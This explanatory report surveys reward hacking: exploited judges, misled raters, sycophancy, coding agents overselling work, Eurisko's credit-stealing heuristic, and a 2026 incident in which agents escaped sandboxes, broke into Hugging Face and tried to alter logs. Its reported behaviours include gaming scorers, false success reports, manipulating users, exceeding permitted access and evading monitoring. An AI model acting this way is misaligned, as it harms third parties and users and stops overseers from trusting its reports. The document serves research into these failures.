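The paper's figures imply about 250 responses per step. If 4 percent of them use a string that the judge accepts 10 percent of the time, the model gets about one false reward per step, or 300 over a run of 300 steps. In an earlier experiment with a specially built judge, the model learned the exploit at about that number. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, the rate would stay below 0.17 per step, so the researchers decided not to train against it, and its safety in training remains a prediction. The calculation also explains why a judge that passes an audit with one model may fail with another, since a different model may write the accepted string far more often.

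Judges can also cause harm by rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or decline them, with language models as judges. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that one question. Wrong rejections had much wider effects. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with that judge refused 98 percent of new questions of that kind. To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, and refusals rose from 5 percent to 90 percent.

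Refusals probably spread more easily than false facts because a refusal can answer any question, while a false fact fits only one. A colon or brace that the grader accepts should spread easily for the same reason. The refusals were also hard to notice because they did not show up in the model's overall accuracy or overall refusal rate.

The judges' knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance got better results without a judge by rewarding the model for the answer that most of its samples gave before training. The model earned as much reward this way as it did when trained with the answer key, and it kept answering questions about the capitals of former states.

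## How are human raters misled?

When the reward is a person's approval, training reinforces whatever wins approval, including mistakes the person cannot see. The standard example is a simulated robot that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in 2017 to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the robot's reward came from a reward model trained on a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. Instead of grasping the object, the robot learned to hold its claw between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it had a grip.

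The raters were misled by the camera's single view of the scene, not by carelessness. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reprints the instructions for similar tasks, which asked contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. But Dharna and colleagues note that the raters had only one perspective, and from there a claw in front of an object looks much like a claw around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

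The robot did not need to intend any deception, or even to represent the rater. Presumably the claw passed in front of the object by chance in a few clips, raters preferred those clips, and training made the movement more common. A little arithmetic shows why training does not favour the honest route. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then

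approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 80 percent of the correct outputs and 40 percent of the incorrect ones. They then approve 60 percent of outputs overall. If the model improves until 75 percent of its outputs are correct, approval rises to 70 percent. Approval also rises to 70 percent if the model gets no better at the task but its mistakes become convincing enough that raters approve 60 percent of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to find.

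### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using real people as judges. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a hard algorithmic problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the raters as well as the models.

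The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each output.

Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human ratings. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

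| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The raters chose between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than chance. Even before RLHF they were not much better than chance, which is unsurprising because few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

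The raters kept up their effort with the later model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The earlier model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the later model's were consistent and supported wrong answers with invented statistics that people found persuasive. The later model's programs were also more tangled, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code, and wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent but had an obvious mistake.

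A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has weakened the paper considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the paper's code, including one that cut off the model's input, and a model that doesn't receive the information it needs to answer correctly can still learn to sound persuasive. They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. When they switched to a newer language model and made the set-up slightly more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They did not repeat the programming experiment, but found that its code had cut off about 35 percent of the prompts.

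In the formula above, the bugs held p down, so approval could rise only through t and f. The 45 raters were fooled, and their results are still good evidence of how badly people can judge persuasive mistakes under time pressure, but not that ordinary RLHF produces such mistakes. A task that is too hard for the model could have the same effect as the bugs, but this experiment did not test that. Chandna and colleagues say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

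*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports a separate experiment in which approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, an evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's responses, up 48 percent from the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

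### Targeting susceptible users

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, but users reveal more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, then repeatedly collected new conversations and retrained the model on the ratings.

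"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes four settings in which a model learned from user feedback. In one, a user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. In a third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

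In the fourth setting, which resembled therapy, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. When Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of users susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sound advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, but the model could avoid this by identifying susceptible users from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

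Such a model is hard to catch with ordinary tests. Training often had no effect on the models' scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, and when 2 percent of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers are cautious about reading this as intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

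No real users took part, partly because exposing them to these models would have been unethical. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they describe the smoking-type setting as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training on ratings can lead a model to find and target a small group, but it can't be used to estimate how many real users would reward such advice.

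### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said at the time that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

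OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

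Giving more weight to the users' signal can turn training toward flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores it 2 points below. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the users' signal 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

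Even a slight bias among raters can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can skew a reward and change a model's behaviour. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, that answer scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher under the Bradley–Terry model. Training that fully optimises the score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that originally gave each answer half the time would give the agreeable one 88 percent of the time.

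OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and said it would block releases over such concerns even when the ratings look good.

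### Overselling in real coding sessions

People who use coding agents often judge the work by the agent's own summary, which puts them in much the same position as a rater. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's work. The study counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. The agent must also have been able to report accurately, for example because a failed test appeared in its own output.

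Transluce rated a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production. Claude Opus 5 applied these criteria to each transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol then produced the strongest argument it could against each severe rating and either upheld or overturned it.

The judges found overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and rated 1.8 percent of the sessions severe. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7 percent and 0.1 percent. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product, but its broken question tool returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from. In a much milder case, an agent listed a link as "verified working" although it was on a page behind a login and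 the agent had never seen it.

The 34.7 percent includes minor claims and claims the agent later corrected, so it does not mean that a third of users ended up with broken software. But Transluce also found omissions hard to detect, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something missing. The gap between the two sets of sessions may reflect different users, tasks or models.

Rogero cites the study as evidence that cheating is not limited to tests. The study does not show that training on people's ratings caused the overselling, because Transluce did not examine how the models were trained, and an agent could also learn to overstate its success from an automated judge. How hard the work is to check does seem to matter. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such problems may be more common and more visible in its author's work because it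 involves very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

### What would help raters?

More time should help raters when the evidence is in front of them. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues treated the answers of groups of three to five people with no time limit as correct. They did not compare different time limits for their raters, though, and one of their results is discouraging. The task-specific reward model had learned from evaluations made without a time limit, yet the model trained on it left raters with the highest error rate of the three. Bugs may have affected that result too. Raters' time is also scarce. When OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience while a person spent less than an hour rating it. Watching the same clip for longer would not have exposed the claw's trick, because the clip did not contain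 the evidence raters needed.

The white lines gave those raters the information they needed. The equivalent for the booking assistant would be to show raters the booking tool's error. Tools for checking the work are less reliable, because the rater has to know what to check. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers could run the code on any input, but they mostly tried a few simple ones, and the incorrect programs passed. The benchmark, by contrast, had an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit.

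An AI system can do some of the checking. Transluce's judges compared what agents said with what their tools had returned across thousands of transcripts, which would have taken people far longer. But these judges looked for overselling after the fact, and no model was being trained against them. Williams and colleagues tried AI judges during training, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This harm was harder for the judge to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data was less effective. Even at 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and it improved the models' benchmark scores, which made them look safer than they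 were.

AI critics can also point out flaws to a human rater, who still makes the decision. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one side invents a statistic, the other is meant to point it out. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, but they caution that most research on assisting raters has not tested the assistance on subtle, misleading errors, the ones raters need help with.

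Finally, people could rate an answer after they know its consequences. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket, for example, will not give the booking assistant a thumbs-up. But the delay has to be long enough. In the setting where simulated users considered smoking, they rated the conversation again after acting on the advice. They enjoyed the experience at first, so these later ratings rewarded the model for encouraging them.

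Waiting months for a rating would make training very slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences to let the rater judge with hindsight immediately. Because the rating then depends on the simulation, a false confirmation will still earn approval if the simulation leaves out the resulting missed flight.

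## What happens when a solution reaches the code that runs training or testing?

A solution reaches the training code, the last link in the scoring chain, if it changes or takes over the software that runs episodes, stores scores, updates the model or hosts the test. This requires a route from the task to that software. A chess program normally has none, because it can only choose moves. A coding agent may well have one, because it works on a computer and so does the program that scores it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

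An exploit of the training or testing code can affect many more tasks than other exploits because many tasks share that code. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, one of which has a weak test. An agent that exploits the weak test raises its average score by at most 0.2 percentage points. An agent that changes the function that stores the scores can give itself passing scores on all 500 tasks and on any the designers add later.

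The code that runs training or testing often also keeps the records engineers would use to notice cheating. If a model hard-codes its answers, someone can run the saved program against better tests, but that check will use false data if an agent has changed the saved programs or scores.

### Eurisko and the AI Scientist

The earliest well-known case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a futuristic war game. Eurisko kept a record of each concept and heuristic and rated its worth from 0 to 1,000. For example, it lowered its rating of energy guns from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop them.

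H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that he could not see at first what made it so good, then found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth. In Johnson's slightly different account, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), H59 searched for the concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their creator. In both accounts, H59 did no useful work and gained its worth by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

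H59 needed to change only a little data. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also improve its own control code, but its attempts always introduced bugs. He concluded that a random change to a large program is likely to cause an error. A field for a discoverer's name accepts any name, which probably explains how a fairly blind search could find a beneficial change there without breaking anything.

Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another dangerous heuristic called for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, but it needed no fix because Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first.

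A milder case involves the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 that uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. When some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened.

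This gave The AI Scientist more time but not a higher score, and the language models behind it were not learning from the runs. The case is still relevant because the system could edit a limit its designers had placed on it. Lenat had the same problem with his safeguards.

### Misuse of an internal server during training

OpenAI's agents went much further in 2026, some of them during training. The company ran them in sandboxes, many without direct internet access, and let them fetch software packages from an internal server. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes a training task on May 8 that asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent could not reach the files, so the task was effectively impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the package server and failed.

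On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information they had exchanged there.

The misuse continued in a cybersecurity evaluation, where agents took administrator control of the server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and put a rebuilt version online on July 6. Agents found another way to the internet less than two days later.

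### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. A model proves it succeeded by submitting a flag, a secret string it should be able to get only through the attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, was responsible for most of what followed.

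The agents escaped from their sandbox into OpenAI's research network, then reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, the benchmark-hosting site, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single server, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They also used exposed login details for accounts on other companies' services.

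OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

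Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents might be responsible until July 20, after an alert about unusual activity in its own network.

#### What were the agents after?

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August report also describes them as looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, however, told Forlini that before the attack the agents could already produce the flag for any task without solving it as intended. They concluded that most of the agents' effort went into getting the automated scorer to accept the flags as legitimately obtained, and that the agents attacked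 mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR and Redwood Research had good evidence that agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They read about 1,300 transcripts from July 7 to July 13, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and this was the reason agents gave most often. OpenAI's August report partly supports this finding, since it says that the models tried to erase or alter records of their actions to hide how they had obtained flags. But hundreds of agents took part, and some may well have been looking for answers. Either way, they apparently wanted a higher score on the test, and none of these accounts suggests that they wanted Hugging Face's data for any other purpose.

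The difficulty of a task seems to have strongly affected whether agents discussed it on the message board. In OpenAI's testing, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

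OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This suggests customers would see such behaviour far less often, but it is less reassuring about training and internal testing, where developers often run models without those controls.

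### When training rewards the exploit

ExploitGym was an evaluation and involved no training update, but the events in May occurred partly during training. Rogero calls the claim that training reinforces successful cheating "almost tautologically true".

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a share q of attempts at a task use an exploit, that an exploit earns the reward with probability e, and that an honest attempt earns it with probability h. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more or less common in proportion to how often they succeed, the new share q′ satisfies

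q′ / (1 − q′) = (e / h) × q / (1 − q).

If exploits succeed half the time and honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows tenfold in each round. An exploit that starts in 1 of every 1,000 attempts reaches about 1 percent of attempts after one round, 9 percent after two and 50 percent after three. Real training usually changes the ratio in smaller steps, but in the same direction. On an impossible task, honest attempts never succeed, so exploits collect all the reward.

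OpenAI found exploits of this kind when it searched its old training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, although it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly and earned the reward. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned the reward.

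These forms of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most were ordinary leakage, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant in that analysis, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

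OpenAI concludes that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. The dates fit, because the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 came from a model trained while the first board was in use. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without these exploits, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement. The models may also have become better at finding weaknesses as their general ability grew. OpenAI suggests that some of the improvised communication began when models generalised from legitimate training in working with other agents.

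If reinforcement was a major cause, repairing the server removed one exploit but left the model's tendency to look for others. To weaken that tendency, developers would have to notice the exploit during training or train the model again.

Rogero writes that OpenAI didn't know about the activity until the server crashed in July. OpenAI, however, says that one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that staff had linked suspicious traffic to the evaluation by June 27. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand what the messages meant. Even after someone sees an exploit, training will keep rewarding it until someone stops the run or corrects the reward.

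Rogero cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. If this happens in other training runs, rewarding one exploit could make later ones harder to detect.

### Tampering with reward, or breaking in to get it?

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as interfering with the reward function or with the information it receives, and they propose designs meant to remove the incentive to do so. Only some of these cases fit that strict definition. Stealing an answer, however serious, does not fit because it leaves both the function and its inputs alone.

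| Case | What the system did | Reward tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | Added its name to the records that determined its worth | Yes |
| The AI Scientist | Tried to extend its experiments' time limit | No |
| Package server, from May 2026 | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | No, misuse and then intrusion |
| The copied library | Broke into the store that held the original program | No, intrusion to get the answer |
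| The social media post | Took control of the machine to set the time | No, intrusion to complete the task |
| Hugging Face | Broke into another company's systems | No, intrusion in pursuit of a score |
| ExploitGym logs | Tried to alter the record of its own actions | Yes, attempted |

An agent that edits one task's test files also tampers with its reward, but usually only for that task. H59 is the clearest case of reward tampering in the table because it falsified the records that Eurisko used to assign worth. The social media post is harder to classify because the agent used methods far outside those permitted, but the post did show the required time, so the check was accurate.

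The attack on Hugging Face could have been preparation for tampering. If METR and Redwood Research are right, the agents broke in to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The break-in itself did not change any score, so it counts as an intrusion rather than tampering. This distinction does not indicate how much harm a case does. H59 affected only Lenat's own program, while the intrusion harmed a company that had no part in the test.

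Another attempt in July came close to tampering with the scorer's input. An agent planted a doctored copy of the software that one of the test's target machines was supposed to run. If the machine had loaded it, the agent would have controlled its target and could have completed the task without finding a real way in. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the copy.

OpenAI also reports that when it observed agents trying to falsify their records, none of the attempts changed the logs available to its graders and monitors. The agents were very open about these attempts in their reasoning, which made the attempts easier to find. But an agent that had changed those logs would have been harder to observe, so OpenAI could have missed successful attempts.

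## Can each case be assigned to one class?

Some of the cases above could have gone in more than one section. For instance, the simulated claw that only seemed to hold an object misled human raters through a camera, so it could be classed under human raters or sensors. Researchers have sorted such cases by several principles, and the resulting classifications often conflict.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) groups cases by the mistake in the task's design. In one example, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead, which put that face on top. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a badly specified outcome. The other causes they discuss are poorly designed shaping rewards, errors in a reward learned from human feedback, simulator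 bugs and reward tampering.

Wang and colleagues sort cases into four levels by what the policy exploits. At the feature level, the policy exaggerates surface traits that score well, such as length. At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that are hidden in the final answer, for example by inventing an explanation. At the evaluator level, it exploits a judge's weaknesses, and at the environment level, it interferes with tools, tests, logs or cameras. Dharna and colleagues use only two groups, flawed reward signals and weakly constrained environments.

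Two newer schemes focus on language models. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions for testing whether models can detect reward hacking. TRACE sorts 54 techniques into ten categories, grouped under four targets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merges parts of eleven public datasets, including TRACE, and relabels them with six kinds of behaviour.

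| Scheme | Sorts cases by | Classes | The claw | An agent that rewrites its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Mistake in the task's design | Shaping reward, final outcome, learned reward, simulator bug, reward tampering | Learned reward | Probably reward tampering |
| Wang and colleagues | What the policy exploits | Feature, representation, evaluator, environment | Environment | Environment |
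| Dharna and colleagues | Part that needs repair | Flawed reward signal, weak environment | Flawed reward signal | No example |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Target in a coding task | Evaluation infrastructure, solution code, information sources, runtime system | Outside its scope | Evaluation infrastructure |
| Quan and colleagues | Kind of behaviour | Output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering, deception | No example | Evaluation gaming or reward tampering |
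| First failed boundary | Link where an assumption fails | Simulator, sensor, evaluator, human rater, training code | Sensor | Evaluator |

Wang and colleagues use levels that also describe how sophisticated an exploit is, which makes some levels hard to tell apart. They list formatting tricks at the feature level, but formatting tailored to a judge at the evaluator level. The difference is whether the model has learned to treat the judge as something it can manipulate, and responses at the two levels could contain exactly the same text. Wang and colleagues also put sycophancy at the feature level, but describe a "representation-level" form in which the model builds arguments around the user's beliefs and suppresses evidence against them.

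Sorting by boundary avoids this problem because both formatting tricks exploit a learned judge, whatever the model has learned about that judge. But whoever sorts the cases has to know what the designers assumed, which can be just as hard to find out.

### Hard cases

The claw case is easier to classify than it appears in the table. The camera's picture did not show whether the claw had a grip, so the first failed boundary is the sensor. The raters may have failed too, if a careful person who knew about the trick would have withheld approval, but that failure would come after the sensor's. OpenAI's fix also changed the picture, not the raters. Dharna and colleagues present the case as an exploit of human perception, but in summarising that group of cases they attribute it to "observation encoding", which is closer to a sensor.

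An agent that played Pokémon Red is harder to classify. According to Dharna and colleagues, its developer, Whidden, encouraged it to explore by rewarding it for seeing new screens. A program compared a shrunken copy of each screen with the copies it had stored, and gave a reward if none was a close match. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for novelty.

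Whidden's agent earned rewards without going anywhere, because moving flowers kept changing the game's screen. The game ran normally and the screen showed it accurately. If Whidden's rule was to reward new screens, a perfect referee would have rewarded each new arrangement of flowers, so the objective was flawed. If the rule was to reward new places, the referee would have given no reward, and the agent exploited a scoring program that counted new screens as new places. The sensor could also be blamed, since map coordinates would have shown that the agent was going nowhere. A flawed objective seems the best classification because Whidden describes the reward as one for novelty "based on the game's screen", but those few words are the only evidence for it.

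In other cases the class is clear but the subclass is not. CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one style to another, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs. A learned judge checked whether the maps looked real, and a fixed formula measured how closely the final photograph matched the original. The system learned to hide the photograph's details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern. The judge accepted these maps, at least at first, and the formula gave a good score to a close copy even if the system had not learned what the features on the map meant. The exploit needed weaknesses in both the judge and the formula, so it belongs to the evaluator class but not clearly to either subclass.

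### Does the class describe the exploit or the repair?

Dharna and colleagues sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. They count the StarCraft II hand-over, in which the game's built-in player took over the agents' units, as a weak environment because the developers changed the boundary logic. They say it would have counted as an exploit of the reward if the developers had penalised the agents for the hand-over instead. They also say that the case of the hiders who ran away forever behind a wall could have gone in either group, but they classified it as a weak environment because the researchers had changed both the environment and the reward.

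The two repairs can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point, that the agents win 60 percent of battles by themselves, and that the built-in player wins 90 percent. With a penalty of c for handing over control, leaving the area earns 0.9 − c on average and staying earns 0.6. Any penalty above 0.3 therefore makes staying the better choice, just as a patch would. (The patch is still the safer repair. Early in training the agents might win only 10 percent of their battles, and the penalty would then have to exceed 0.8.)

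Classifying a case by the repair the developers chose describes their decision rather than what the agents did. It also can't help them choose a repair, because the case has no class until they have made one. Sorting by repair is easier to check, since anyone can look up what the developers changed, while sorting by assumption requires someone to reconstruct what they had assumed. In the StarCraft case, the assumption about who controlled the units failed in the simulator, regardless of which repair the developers made.

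### Re-sorting Terminal Wrench

A scheme also has to work on cases that its inventors did not pick. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told language models to look for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended. They confirmed exploits in 331 tasks and published 3,632 exploit runs by three models. (A later paper's abstract, reproduced by OpenTrain, gives 323 environments and the same number of runs.) Because the researchers asked for exploits, the counts do not show how often models use each trick unprompted.

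The dataset has eleven categories, and a run can belong to several. The labels total 6,447, or about 1.8 per run, so the counts in the table overlap.

| Category | Labels | First failed boundary | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: code with no real logic | 2,243 | Evaluator, incomplete checks | Good |
| Output spoofing: made-up outputs | 1,071 | Evaluator, incomplete checks | Good |
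| Constraint loophole: obeys the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Evaluator or flawed objective | Poor |
| Structural extraction: reads the checks or the answers | 529 | Evaluator, leakage | Good |
| Binary hijacking: replaces system tools or libraries | 428 | Sensor or evaluator, altered | Partial |
| Algorithmic simplification: a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 | Evaluator or none | Poor |
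| Mutable-input tampering: changes shared state | 322 | Sensor or evaluator, altered | Partial |
| Keyword gaming: unused code that satisfies a text check | 312 | Evaluator, incomplete checks | Good |
| Metric spoofing: manipulates timers, counters or scores | 236 | Sensor or evaluator | Partial |
| Security downgrading: weakens security but reports compliance | 80 | Depends on the run | Poor |
| Deceptive rationalisation: presents an exploit as legitimate | 38 | None | Poor |

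The four categories that fit well contain 64 percent of the labels (4,155). Another 15 percent fit partly, because the category shows what the agent altered but not how that was used in scoring. A hijacked program might be the clock that times a solution, which is a sensor, or the tool that compares the solution's output with the right answer, which is part of the evaluator. Someone would have to read each run to find out which it was.

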